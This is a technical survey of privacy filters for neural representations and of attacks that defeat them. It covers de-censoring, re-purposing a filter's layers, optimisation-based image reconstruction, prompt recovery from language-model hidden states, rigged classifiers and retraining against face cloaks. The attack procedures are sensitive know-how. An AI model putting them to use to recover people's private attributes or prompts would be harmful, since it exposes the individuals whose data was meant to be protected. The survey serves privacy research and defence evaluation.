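These attackers had labelled representations but no access to the filter or the original tweets, and each was a network with a single hidden layer. A white-box attacker could do at least as well.

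### De-censoring

Song and Shmatikov tested two kinds of filter on seven datasets. The adversarial kind follows the minimax recipe. The information-theoretic kind has no adversary and instead trains the filter to maximise

I(Z; Y) − β·I(Z; X) − λ·I(Z; S).

The first term keeps information about the task label, the second discards information about the input in general, and the third discards information about the sensitive attribute. A program can't calculate these quantities exactly, so it optimises a bound on them, using a decoder trained to rebuild X from Z and the true value of S, much like that of Simai and colleagues.

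Song and Shmatikov gave their attacker auxiliary data half the size of the training set and the same two-hidden-layer architecture as the training adversary. They found far more leakage than an earlier study of adversarial filters, which had used logistic regression as the attacker.

They then tried a stronger attack, de-censoring, which Zheng and Li later used against InfoCensor. It needs only query access to the filter.

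1. Train an auxiliary network to predict S from unfiltered auxiliary records.
2. For each auxiliary record, compute the filtered representation Z and the auxiliary network's internal features.
3. Train a translator to turn Z into those features, by minimising the squared distance between them.
4. At the same time, train a classifier to predict S from the translator's output.
5. Apply the translator and the classifier to the victim's Z.

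The translator can recover information that an ordinary retrained attacker misses, probably because the internal features give the attacker many facts about each record, all relevant to S, while a label gives only one.

The table gives the accuracy of the attacks. Where there are two figures, the first is for the basic retraining attack and the second for de-censoring.

| Data and hidden attribute | Base rate | No filter | Adversarial filter | Information-theoretic filter |
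|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records, age group | 16.00% | 32.52% | 32.00%, 32.55% | 26.60%, 27.05% |
| UTKFace, race | 42.52% | 62.18% | 53.28%, 59.38% | 53.30%, 54.31% |
| FaceScrub, identity | 1.42% | 33.65% | 30.23%, 40.37% | 10.61%, 16.40% |
| Places365, type of scene | 1.37% | 31.03% | 12.56%, 19.71% | 2.29%, 3.10% |
| Tweets, author | 6.93% | 38.46% | 34.27%, 36.55% | not tested |
| Yelp reviews, author | 15.88% | 33.09% | 27.32%, 31.36% | not tested |
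| PIPA, faces from the same photo | 68.50% | 87.95% | 69.96% | 82.02% |

On UTKFace, the adversarial filter seemed to remove 45% of the attacker's advantage over the base rate. After de-censoring, it had removed only 14%.

Song and Shmatikov's FaceScrub figures for the adversarial filter are inconsistent. They report that de-censoring added 12.24 points and brought the attack to 40.37%, which implies 28.13% beforehand, but their main results give 30.23%. The gain is at least ten points either way. Oddly, the attack with de-censoring also did better on filtered representations than the basic attack did on unfiltered ones. De-censoring only processes Z and can't add information to it, so the basic attack probably understates what the unfiltered representations reveal. A fair comparison would use de-censoring on both filtered and unfiltered representations.

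The filters' effect on task accuracy varied widely.

| Data and task | No filter | Adversarial filter | Information-theoretic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records, mortality index | 84.3% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| UTKFace, gender | 90.4% | 90.2% | 88.2% |
| FaceScrub, gender | 98.8% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| Places365, indoor or outdoor | 91.4% | 90.8% | 89.8% |
| Tweets, author's age | 76.2% | 58.0% | not tested |
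| Yelp reviews, score | 57.8% | 56.8% | not tested |
| PIPA, identity | 77.3% | 52.0% | 29.6% |

Song and Shmatikov conclude that filters cannot suppress sensitive attributes without destroying the task. Their results with adversarial filters support this conclusion better than their results with information-theoretic ones. On Places365, the information-theoretic filter reduced the attack's success rate from 31% to about 3%, even after de-censoring, and lowered task accuracy by 1.6 points. On FaceScrub, it roughly halved the attack's success rate and lowered task accuracy by about one point. The filter still leaked on both datasets, but discarding information about the input in general, as the β term does, apparently made de-censoring less effective.

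Strengthening the filters didn't reliably weaken the attack. On FaceScrub and tweets, giving the adversary more weight in training lowered task accuracy but barely weakened the attack. On UTKFace and Yelp, it made the attack more accurate. Song and Shmatikov suggest that the adversary may have dominated training. In the information-theoretic filters, raising β did weaken the attack, but could prevent the network from learning its task. Raising λ, the weight on the sensitive attribute, stopped the network from learning on three datasets and didn't weaken the attack.

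Both methods also need training examples in which the attribute varies. For example, the gender classifiers trained on faces of a single race still revealed race, but neither method could have learned to hide it because race didn't vary in the training data.

### Re-purposing a filter's layers

An attacker who obtains a model can also keep some of its layers, attach a new classifier and train the combination to predict the sensitive attribute from a small set of labelled records. Song and Shmatikov call this attack re-purposing. The resulting model takes raw photographs or text as input, so it doesn't directly break the protection of a released Z, but it helps an attacker who has too few labels to train a good classifier from scratch.

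With labelled sets 2% to 10% of the size of the original training data, re-purposed models identified people in FaceScrub 7 to 15 percentage points more accurately than models trained from scratch. The gain was 7 to 13 points for identifying who wrote a tweet. In the paper's results for patient records, re-purposed models did slightly worse in three of five tests, although its text states that they always did better.

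Adversarial training of the last layer doesn't prevent re-purposing, since the attacker can take an earlier layer. Song and Shmatikov applied adversarial training to each layer of the FaceScrub gender classifier in turn. At moderate strength, applying it to the first or second layer removed nearly all the benefit of re-purposing and lowered gender accuracy by 1.7 to 6 points. At full strength, it lowered gender accuracy by 45 points when applied to the first layer and 20 when applied to the second.

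### Filters that held up better

*Not All Features Are Equal* (Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues, 2021) describes Cloak, a filter trained without an adversary. Cloak learns how much random noise each pixel value in a photograph can take before an already trained task classifier loses accuracy. The phone then replaces each value that can take a lot of noise with a constant. The constant is the same for everyone, so even an attacker with the weights can't recover the original value from the constant itself.

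The task was to detect smiles in CelebA photographs. The attackers used VGG-16, a large image classifier, to infer whether the person wore glasses or had black hair. On unfiltered photographs, it was right 96.4% of the time for glasses and 88.2% for black hair.

| Share of the photograph replaced | Attackers at chance | Smile accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 91.8% |
| 95.6% | Frozen | about 86.6% |
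| 98.3% | Frozen and retrained | 78.9% |

This is a serious test because the retrained attackers had unlimited access to filtered photographs. Smile accuracy was nearly eight points lower when the filter defended against them than when it defended against frozen attackers, and the filter kept about 2,600 of the 150,528 numbers in each photograph. However, the choice of attributes favoured the filter. Hair and glasses are mostly visible away from the mouth, which a smile detector relies on. The test did not include race or gender, which affect the whole face.

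Martinsson and colleagues remove an attribute and then put a random value in its place. The first network edits a photograph so that its adversary is uncertain whether, for example, the person is smiling. Aiming for uncertainty avoids the mirroring that occurs when a filter tries to make its adversary confidently wrong. A second network then adds a smile or a neutral mouth at random. A limit on distortion keeps the result close to the original photograph.

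At the smallest distortion, the filter fooled a frozen classifier, which predicted the fake expression 82.4% of the time. But a classifier retrained on filtered photographs predicted the true expression 88.7% of the time. The table gives the retrained classifier's accuracy for the full method and for each network alone.

| Method | Distortion limit 0.001 | Limit 0.005 | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
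| Removal only | 89.3% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Replacement only | 90.7% | 91.2% | 91.5% | 78.7% |
| Removal, then replacement | 88.7% | 85.9% | 83.2% | 54.1% |

Only replacing the expression with a random one fails because the random expression is often the same as the real one, so the network can leave the photograph unchanged. An attacker who can tell edited photographs from unedited ones then knows when to reverse their prediction. Random mirroring of the two clouds avoids this problem only because mirrored points look just like unmirrored ones. When Martinsson and colleagues tried StarGAN, a published image editor whose results look convincing to people, retrained attackers still recovered the attribute about 90% of the time. Removing the expression before replacing it makes every released photograph synthetic.

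The attack's accuracy came close to chance only at 50 times the smallest distortion. Martinsson and colleagues measured usefulness by averaging the accuracy of ordinary classifiers for the other facial attributes. Their method did better on this measure than removal alone at nearly every distortion limit, but not for gender and lipstick at extreme distortions.

In *DISCO*, Singh, Chopra and colleagues separate the filter from the layers that learn the task. The layers on the phone train only for the task and produce a stack of feature maps called channels. For each photograph, a separate pruning network scores the channels and sets a chosen share of them to zero. Only the pruning network trains against an adversary. The table shows how accurately a new attacker recovered the hidden attribute after training on a small number of labelled representations.

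| Filter | Race in FairFace, attack | Gender classification | Gender in CelebA, attack | Smile detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 82.4% | 72.9% | 91.6% |
| Maximum-entropy adversarial training | 23.6% | 80.2% | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 19.3% | 81.5% | 67.5% | 90.5% |
| DISCO | 19.0% | 81.5% | 61.2% | 91.0% |

DISCO reduced task accuracy by less than one point and leaked the least of the three filters, although its lead on race was tiny. One of the other filters made gender easier to infer than using no filter. The training adversary performed near chance against all three filters, and Singh and colleagues warn that looking only at this adversary may give a false sense of privacy. Their attacker was fairly weak because it had few labels. DISCO's benefit shrank when the hidden attribute was closely related to the task. With smile detection as the task,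 DISCO reduced the attacker's accuracy on nose size from 61.6% to 55.9%, but on whether the mouth was open only from 81.4% to 78.3%.

A third result needs correcting. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten equally common classes, the paper reports 22.3% accuracy for an attacker predicting whether an image shows something living. Because there are only two possible answers, the attacker could reverse every guess and be right 77.7% of the time. The paper probably swapped the task and the hidden attribute, and the attacker was predicting which of the ten classes the image belonged to. If so, 22.3% is more than twice the base rate of 10%.

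### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Giving the adversary more training doesn't solve the problem. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity while hiding the animals' sex, the tissue and the source of the data. They wanted predictions that hold up across laboratories, but the method is the same as for privacy. They updated the adversary five times in every training step to make it a strong attacker. Its loss rose and then levelled off, and its predictions became less correlated with the true attributes, as they should if the filter is working.

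A logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered considerable information about the attributes. It generally recovered less as the weight on the adversary increased, but not at every step. Paul and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have had too little capacity, or that the attributes were correlated with age. Lack of capacity can't be the whole explanation, because the adversary had several layers and a linear attacker outperformed it. More likely, the adversary never caught up with the filter, which kept changing during training.

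Öztürk and colleagues found the same gap with face embeddings. They tested ten earlier filters against four kinds of attacker, which trained on filtered embeddings from one face collection and then attacked people in others. A filter's training classifier could be at chance while an attacker trained afterwards still predicted the attribute. TEMPER did better, recognising 82.4% of matching pairs of faces with gender decodability at or below 52.5%, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method. When the team removed parts of the method in turn, they found that most of the improvement came from starting with a compressed embedding that already recognised faces well, and from a penalty for changing how similar two photographs of the same person look, rather than from the adversary.

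This result gives some hope for adversarial training, but it may not hold for other data, since adversarially trained filters did badly in the X-ray tests by Parikh and colleagues.

Other recent studies test filters against attackers stronger than the adversary used in training. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* used an attacker with about twice that adversary's capacity. The paper calls a guarantee against every unseen attacker impossible. Tests of this kind can't provide one, but a proof that the filter's output is independent of S does.

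*FairNVT* (2026) splits an image representation into a task part and a sensitive part and adds noise to the sensitive part. Its test attackers include networks with three and ten hidden layers, and attackers who average 5 or 50 noisy copies. The deeper networks recovered more of the sensitive attribute, though it remained substantially harder to predict. Some of the leak was in the task part, which has no added noise, so an attacker can exploit it with a single copy.

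### What a failed attack can show

A failed attack is evidence about attackers with similar models, training and amounts of labelled data. A larger test makes that evidence more precise. An accuracy of 50% on 10,000 balanced records puts the attacker's true accuracy between about 49% and 51%. The same accuracy on Hamm's 100 photographs would put it between about 40% and 60%.

An evaluator should also check that the attacker could have succeeded. High accuracy on unfiltered data is a weak check, because the filter may have encoded the attribute in a form that the same network can't learn to detect. A better check is to add a weak, known signal of the attribute to the filter's output and see whether the attacker detects it. If it doesn't, its failure on the real output is little evidence that the filter removed the attribute.

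Even a precise test with a capable attacker can miss a complete leak. As a contrived example, suppose a filter encodes a two-valued attribute S in 40 bits. For each release, it draws 39 bits at random, then sets the last so that the number of ones is even if S = 0 and odd if S = 1. Any 39 of the bits are independent of S. Neural networks are notoriously bad at learning such patterns from examples, so a retrained attacker would probably stay at 50% accuracy even with very many labelled records. But an attacker who reads the filter's code can always recover S by counting the ones.

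## What the attacker gains from holding the weights

The contrived 40-bit filter shows that, in principle, holding the filter can determine whether an attack succeeds. The practical question is how much more an attacker can do with the weights, since the basic retraining attack needs only queries and already succeeds against many filters.

### What the weights add to queries

Most obviously, an attacker who holds the weights can run unlimited private queries. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) describes an attack that depends on them. A language model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a vector called the hidden state at each position. The first hidden state depends only on the first token, so the attacker runs the model on every possible token and keeps the one whose state matches the observed one. They then find the second token the same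 way, and so on. For a 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this takes at most 12.8 million trials. If the model were available only through a server, its operator could refuse to run that many.

The attacker can also use the weights to compute gradients, which show how to change an input to bring the output closer to a target, and can build an attack model from the filter's layers, as in re-purposing. Even the architecture alone is useful. In *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025), a "gray-box" attacker uses it to design a decoder that suits the filter.

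Weights can also make up for missing data. Many image networks store the average and variance of each internal feature over the training set. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, describes an attack that uses these stored statistics to invert a network piece by piece without auxiliary data.

### Reconstruction as an optimisation

He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, reconstruct a photograph from an observed representation z by looking for the image x that minimises

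‖f(x) − z‖² + λ·TV(x).

The first term is small when the filter turns x into something close to z. The second, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth images. Its weight is λ.

1. Start with a uniformly grey image.
2. Run it through the filter and calculate the objective.
3. Use the filter's weights to find how each pixel affects the objective, and adjust all the pixels slightly to lower it.
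4. Repeat 500 times for a filter with few layers, or 5,000 times for a deep one.

The second term matters when several images fit z equally well. If a filter released only the sum of two neighbouring pixels, and the sum was 10, the attacker couldn't tell (5, 5) from (0, 10) from the sum alone. The smoothness term favours (5, 5). The more the filter discards, the more the attacker must rely on what images usually look like.

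An attacker without the weights can instead query the filter with many images and train a decoder to turn Z back into an image. Neither method requires knowing which attribute the filter hides. Once the attacker has a recognisable face, they can inspect it or run ordinary classifiers on it for race, age, glasses or any other attribute, including ones the designer never considered. But if S is race and Z is independent of it, the race visible in the reconstructed face is only a guess.

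### Weights against queries on the same network

He, Zhang and Lee cut two networks after various numbers of convolutional layers and compared attackers with different access to them. One network classified handwritten digits and the other classified the small colour images of CIFAR-10. The scores below measure the structural similarity between each original image and its reconstruction, where 1 means the two are identical. The team treats a reconstruction that scores under 0.3 as unrecognisable.

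| What the attacker has | Digits, 2 layers | CIFAR-10, 1 layer | CIFAR-10, 4 layers | CIFAR-10, 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter's weights | 0.600 | 0.996 | 0.694 | 0.163 |
| Queries, images like the training data | 0.805 | 0.999 | 0.680 | 0.220 |
| Queries, random noise only | 0.431 | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.044 |
| Task classifier, similar images, filter's architecture | 0.465 | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.010 |
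| Task classifier, similar images | 0.323 | 0.155 | 0.047 | 0.079 |

An attacker with suitable images did about as well with queries as with the weights, and sometimes better. The weights clearly helped when the querying attacker had only random noise to send.

The last two attackers could not query the filter, but they had the server's task classifier. They trained a stand-in for the filter until the classifier gave correct answers on its output, then used the stand-in to reconstruct images. This worked well against a one-layer filter if they knew its architecture, but failed against a four-layer filter.

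The table does not separate the attacker's access from the technique used. Anyone who holds the weights can also generate pairs and train an inverse network, so with suitable images a white-box attacker can always achieve whichever of the first two scores is better. These networks were also not trained to hide anything.

Later papers differ on which attack is stronger. *Privacy-Preserving Autoencoder for Collaborative Object Detection* (2024) treats an inverse network trained on the original dataset as the most powerful attack and designs its defence against it. But in *Privacy-preserving Security Inference Towards Cloud-Edge Collaborative Using Differential Privacy* (2022), the inverse network did worse than the attack that used the weights.

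### Faces rebuilt from filtered images

In *Privacy Safe Representation Learning via Frequency Filtering Encoder*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2022) reconstructed faces from images filtered to hide gender while keeping smiles detectable. They trained a decoder on pairs of original and filtered CelebA images, without using the filters' weights. Thirty people then judged the gender of 30 reconstructed faces per filter, half of them men's. The table compares the judges' success with that of a classifier retrained on the filtered images, for which Jeong and colleagues put chance at 57.4%.

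| Filter | Retrained classifier, gender | People viewing reconstructions | Smile accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 91.7% | over 90% | 85.4% |
| Adversarially trained network | 87.2% | over 90% | 93.1% |
| DISCO | 61.2% | over 90% | 91.0% |
| Low-pass filter only | 76.5% | 56.9% | 63.7% |
| Network, then low-pass filter | 61.6% | 45.8% | 93.3% |

The DISCO row stands out. The decoder works only from the filtered image, so if people can read gender from its reconstructions, some attacker can read it equally well from the filtered image. The 61.2%, which matches the figure Singh and colleagues reported, must then have greatly understated the leak, unless the version of DISCO that Jeong and colleagues attacked leaked more than the original. The people had an easier test, because an ordinary classifier had correctly recognised the gender of all 30 faces, but that hardly explains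 a gap of nearly 30 points.

The low-pass filter, which deletes fine detail, failed in the opposite way. People could barely tell the gender of the reconstructed faces, but a retrained classifier identified it correctly three times out of four. Filters therefore need to be tested with both people and retrained classifiers.

Jeong and colleagues' method, in the last row, passes an image through an adversarially trained network and then removes everything except the most gradual changes in colour and brightness. The output looks like globs of colour. The method did well on both tests, but neither attack used the weights.

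### Hidden states of language models

Split inference is also used for language models, whose weights are often public. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) points out that splitting even a proprietary model among several parties reveals weights to them.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that language models of the standard design almost surely produce different hidden states for different prompts. Exact hidden states therefore determine the whole text and every attribute it reveals. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used gradients to recover 10-token prompts from the last layer of GPT-2, a small older model. They recovered 66.9% exactly, and 97.5% after widening the set of candidate tokens.

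*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on larger models with and without access to the weights. The white-box attack searches for input vectors that reproduce the observed hidden states, then looks up the nearest tokens. The black-box attack trains a translation model on pairs of prompts and hidden states. The table shows how well each attack recovered long prompts from hidden states, mostly those of the middle layer. The score is 100 if an attack recovers every token and adds no others.

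| Target model and prompts | With the weights | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, mental health | 88 | 91 |
| Llama-3-8B, mental health | about 97 | 79 |
| Llama-3-8B, coding | 92 or more | 41 |

The comparison is rough because the two attacks were tested on different numbers of prompts, and for the 8B model, the translation model had been trained on the hidden states of a close relative, Llama-3.1. Still, as in the image study, the weights helped most when the attacker lacked data like the victim's. The translation model was trained on general prompts and did badly on coding questions, whereas the white-box attack needs no examples of what the victim might write.

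Weights close to the target's were much less useful than the exact weights. When the target was a modified version of Llama-3, the attackers had only the original, which they tuned to imitate the target. Their best score on the mental-health prompts was 43.

### Bounds on reconstruction

A defender can add noise and calculate how well any attacker could reconstruct the input. Suppose Z = f(x) + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of f. The Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of Z changes with x, is then JᵀJ/σ². By the Cramér–Rao inequality, a standard result in statistics, any unbiased reconstruction has a total mean squared error of at least

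σ² · trace((JᵀJ)⁻¹).

The bound already assumes that the attacker knows f and σ, so stealing the weights doesn't weaken it. But it applies only to unbiased estimates, meaning those that are correct on average for every possible input, and a real attacker has no reason to restrict themselves to these. Someone who knows what faces look like can pull each guess towards a typical face and get a smaller error.

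More importantly, limiting how well an attacker can reconstruct an input doesn't limit how well they can infer a sensitive attribute. Suppose photographs have 10,000 pixels and differ only by group, with every pixel 0.05 brighter than average in one group and 0.05 darker in the other. The filter adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each pixel. An attacker's unbiased estimate of a pixel is then typically off by at least 1, twenty times the signal. But averaging all the pixels reduces the noise's standard deviation to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Each group's mean is five standard deviations from the midpoint between them, so the attacker almost always guesses the right group.

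A defender who tests only one attack can also overestimate how well noise protects the representations. The white-box attack of Dong and colleagues recovered nothing meaningful even under the weakest differential-privacy noise they tried, while the translation model still worked. When they instead added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the model's input vectors, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell below 40%, but the noise barely affected the translation model. Noise of 0.05 stopped the attack but reduced the exam score to about chance.

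*Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, a company's paper proposing such a filter, relies on compression instead. It proves that a continuous filter that outputs fewer numbers than it receives must sometimes give different inputs the same output, so even an attacker with the weights has no exact inverse. The theorem is correct for a continuous range of inputs, but the paper also applies it to the finite-precision numbers inside computers, where it can fail. For example, f(a, b) = a + b/1000 packs two whole numbers from 0 to 999 into one number without losing information. The lack of an inverse also doesn't protect S, because a filter that outputs only a person's race can't be inverted but still reveals race.

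### Secret keys and per-user filters

Another defense is to keep part of the filter secret. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) argues that withholding a model's first layer appears to be enough to stop certain attacks that reconstruct training data, but it reports no experiment testing this. Withholding a filter's first layer would deny an attacker the gradients, but an attacker who can still query the filter could collect the input-output pairs needed to train an inverse network.

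A per-user filter gives each phone its own secret key. For example, each phone could rotate Martinsson and colleagues' two clouds about the origin by its own random angle. An attacker who doesn't know the angle can use only a point's distance from the origin, which has the same distribution in both groups, so S is hidden. The server has the same limit, so if its task needs the direction, the phone has to send it the angle, and the server can then infer S too. An attacker can also work out the angle from a single known pair of input and output.

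Keys work better for tasks that only compare two representations from the same person, such as unlocking a phone by face, because rotating both by the same angle leaves the distance between them unchanged. For other tasks, a designer might fine-tune a slightly different filter for each user. The results of Dong and colleagues suggest that this would hinder an attack through the weights more than it would hinder a trained attack, since their translation model still scored 79 after moving from Llama-3.1 to Llama-3.

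### The attacker without labels

*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* also argues that stolen representations are of little use by themselves. To train an attack, an attacker needs to know the sensitive attribute for some of the people represented, and needs an identifier, timestamp or other key to match those attributes to the representations. Without labels, "the attacker has protected records but no supervised training signal."

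This argument is reasonable for a thief who finds only a log of representations, but it assumes that the filter, and the ability to run it on chosen inputs, stay inside the customer's trusted systems. Anyone who holds the filter can make labelled pairs from other people's records, without any link to the stolen ones. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) uses this approach to recover prompts. Its attackers ran public prompts through a public model offline, recorded the hidden states and trained a decoder on the pairs. They then applied the decoder to hidden states predicted from a device's electromagnetic emissions.

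An attacker who holds the filter still needs suitable labelled data. For face photographs, public collections with race labels are enough. One of the company's tests used credit records with 737 engineered features, and an outsider would struggle to find labelled records in that format, though an insider at another lender might not. The paper also proposes that hospitals share one model trained on representations from all of them. Their filters would presumably have to be the same or closely compatible for that to work, so any participating hospital could make labelled pairs from its own patients' data.

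An attacker who has the task classifier but not the filter could try training a substitute filter, as He, Zhang and Lee did. Their results suggest that this is difficult when the original filter is deep.

The company did test an attacker who had obtained linked labels. The attack beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin on two of eight datasets. The margin was 35 percentage points for predicting whether a handwritten digit was odd and 40 for predicting whether a garment was for the upper body. Both attributes follow directly from the task label, so no filter that kept the task accurate could have hidden them. The other six results are more encouraging, but they don't show how well the filter would withstand an attacker who used its weights.

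### A provider who hides the attribute in the answer

So far the attacker has taken the weights as given, but a service provider chooses them. *Honest-but-Curious Nets* (Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz, 2021) shows that a provider can train a classifier to encode a sensitive attribute in its ordinary outputs. This works even if the user runs the classifier on their own phone, inspects every weight and sends back only the final output.

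A provider can encode S in the output of a smile detector that returns a probability. An output above 0.5 means the person is smiling, and its distance from 0.5 encodes S. The provider trains the detector to push its output towards 0 or 1 for people with S = 0 and towards 0.5 for people with S = 1. An output of 0.95 then means "smiling, S = 0", and 0.75 means "smiling, S = 1".

The table gives results on CelebA, where an ordinary detector recognised smiles with 92.1% accuracy.

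| Hidden attribute | Attack on ordinary detector | Attack on rigged detector | Smile accuracy, rigged detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 68.2% | 94.2% | 91.7% |
| Heavy makeup | 60.5% | 85.3% | 91.9% |
| Mouth open | 79.2% | 89.1% | 91.8% |
| Wavy hair | 57.9% | 72.4% | 92.0% |

If the user sent the network's raw scores instead of probabilities, the provider could infer gender with 97.2% accuracy, with no loss in smile detection.

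Inspecting the weights is unlikely to expose the trick, because the network has an ordinary architecture. Its outputs tend to be less confident than usual, but Malekzadeh and colleagues found that the provider can make them more confident by giving up some accuracy on the hidden attribute. A suspicious user who guessed which attribute to test could run the retraining attack on the detector's outputs. A simpler protection is to send only "smiling" or "not smiling". The provider would then have to make the detector give some wrong answers about smiles to convey anything about S beyond what the smile reveals.

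### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have isolated how much the weights help an attacker infer an attribute from a filter's output. The comparisons above measure reconstruction, mostly from networks not trained to hide anything, and they change the attack method as well as the attacker's access.

A controlled test of how much the weights help would freeze one filter trained to hide S and give every attacker the same auxiliary records, computing budget and victims. The first attacker would get a fixed set of labelled representations, the second could also query the filter, and the third would have its weights. The third could use any method open to the others, and could also compute gradients, use the filter's layers and read its code. The difference between the second and third attackers' best results would measure the value of the weights. The test should vary the number of labelled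 records, since the weights may matter most when labels are scarce.

Jayaraman and Evans provide the closest evidence. Their attackers did better with a model's weights than with queries to it when they had only 50 records to learn from. But that model was trained on the victims' own records and was not a filter.

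## Tests of filters that fool a classifier without removing the attribute

Perturbation filters alter the data slightly so that a particular classifier guesses the sensitive attribute wrongly. They leave the attribute in the data, whereas the filters described so far try to remove it. The person protecting the data uses adversarial examples to attack the classifier.

### How a small change flips a guess

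Suppose a record consists of 100 numbers. Each averages 0.2 for people with S = 1 and −0.2 for people with S = 0, and varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier adds up the numbers and guesses S = 1 if the sum is positive. The sum averages 20 for one group and −20 for the other, with a standard deviation of 10, so the classifier is right 97.7% of the time.

The classifier's gradient measures how its score changes with each number. Here every number has equal weight, so the filter shifts all 100 by the same amount, just far enough for the sum to cross zero. A typical record needs a shift of about 0.2 per number, small next to the ordinary variation of 1. The frozen classifier's accuracy falls to 2.3%. But as in the mirror example, an attacker who retrains on filtered records learns that the answers have swapped and regains 97.7% accuracy.

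A designer could instead toss a fair coin to choose which answer the classifier should give, and alter the record only if the classifier would give the other one. The frozen classifier's accuracy then drops to 50%. But every altered record now has a sum just past zero, where few unaltered records lie. An attacker with the classifier's weights can compute the sum, identify the altered records and reverse the classifier's guesses for them, which brings the accuracy back to nearly 97.7%. Randomly mirroring the two clouds did not reveal which points the filter had changed.

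Retraining is the natural test for these filters because the designer must choose a perturbation before the attacker chooses a model. Terhörst, Huber and colleagues built this order into their evaluation protocols for face filters. The protocols follow Kerckhoffs' principle and assume an attacker who knows the mechanism and adapts to it. Even an attacker who doesn't adapt may defeat the perturbation by using a different classifier. *Gender Privacy* (2018) describes altered photographs that confused one gender classifier while a commercial face matcher still worked, and warns that such changes may not fool other gender classifiers.

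### AttriGuard and app ratings

Jia and Gong (2018), in *AttriGuard*, used perturbations to stop an attacker from inferring where people live from the apps they rate. Their data covered 16,238 Google Play users, 10,000 apps and 25 cities. The filter has no access to the user's city or the attacker's classifier, so it trains its own classifier.

1. For each city i, find the smallest number of ratings, nᵢ, that the filter must add or change for its own classifier to name that city.
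2. Draw one city at random and make the corresponding changes.

The probability of drawing city i is pᵢ / (μnᵢ + λ), where pᵢ is the city's share of users and nᵢ is the number of changes it requires. The constants μ and λ make the probabilities add up to 1 and keep the average number of changes within a set limit. Cities that require many changes are therefore drawn less often.

Without the filter, a neural network identified the right city for 39% of users, compared with a base rate of 10% from always guessing the most common city. When the filter changed an average of at most four ratings, the accuracy of several attacks fell by 75%, to about the base rate. Even when the filter and the attacker trained their classifiers on entirely different users, the attack's accuracy stayed below 15%.

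Jia and Gong also tested a retrained attacker, a neural network that learned from ratings AttriGuard had altered. It did almost exactly as well as the network that had never seen altered ratings, which is evidence that retraining doesn't always defeat this kind of filter. They attribute the result to a known weakness of adversarial training, which means training a model on perturbed examples. But that weakness appears when new perturbations are computed against the newly trained model, and AttriGuard computes its changes against its own classifier. A likelier reason is that the filter destroys some information. The average user had rated only 23 apps, so four changes alter the ratings substantially, and the city those changes point to is random.

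Two other attackers held up better. One approximated the whole table of ratings with 500 underlying patterns before guessing, which removed some of the noise. Its accuracy started at 27% but fell the slowest, and once the filter changed more than three ratings, only a random forest did better. Jia and Gong didn't retrain the random forest on altered ratings, or try an attacker who looks for records just past the filter's decision boundary. They acknowledge that an attacker who detects the noise might do better, and that their tests cover only one release of each person's data.

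### Cloaks for face photographs

Face cloaks apply the same idea to identity. A company collects labelled photographs from the web and later uses them to recognise people in new pictures, such as those from a street camera. Users can alter the photographs they post, but not the camera's pictures.

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, compute a cloak by choosing a photograph x_T of a very different-looking person. They then search for a change δ to the user's photograph x that minimises

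distance(Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ)), with the visible change kept below a limit.

The face-recognition network Φ turns photographs into embeddings. The company's system learns to associate the user's name with the wrong region of the embedding space, so it doesn't match a plain photograph of the user to that name. Shan and colleagues uploaded 50 cloaked photographs of one co-author to services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. When they used stronger cloaks, none of the services recognised the co-author in any of 32 plain photographs.

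In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) tested Fawkes on a much larger database and got a very different result. Their own tool, also called LowKey, alters a photograph to move its embedding away from the original's in four networks at once, both with and without blurring, so that the change is more likely to work on an unknown system. They altered the database photographs of 100 people and counted how often the services still recognised those people in unaltered photographs.

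| Service and test | Unaltered photographs | With Fawkes | With LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, closest match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, among 50 closest | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, closest match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

LowKey's results are impressive, but the services it was tested on had not adapted to it. Microsoft's service does update its model on the photographs in the database, but cloaks exploit models that learn only from a user's cloaked photographs. To undo the cloak, a tracker needs other people's photographs both with and without the cloak.

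### Retraining on cloaked photographs

Anyone can make pairs of plain and cloaked photographs, because the cloaking tools are public. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, ran Fawkes and LowKey on photographs of up to 265 celebrities and trained a face-recognition network to recognise each celebrity in both versions. They tested it on 20 other people, one at a time, by cloaking all of the person's database photographs and trying to recognise that person in plain ones.

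Before retraining, the network failed to recognise 55% to 77% of the cloaked users' test photographs, compared with 8% for people who used no cloak. After retraining, its error rate for cloaked users was no higher than for the average user. The attack required only the ability to run the cloaking tools, not access to their code or weights. Another network detected cloaked photographs with 99.8% precision and recall, which could draw attention to the people who use cloaks.

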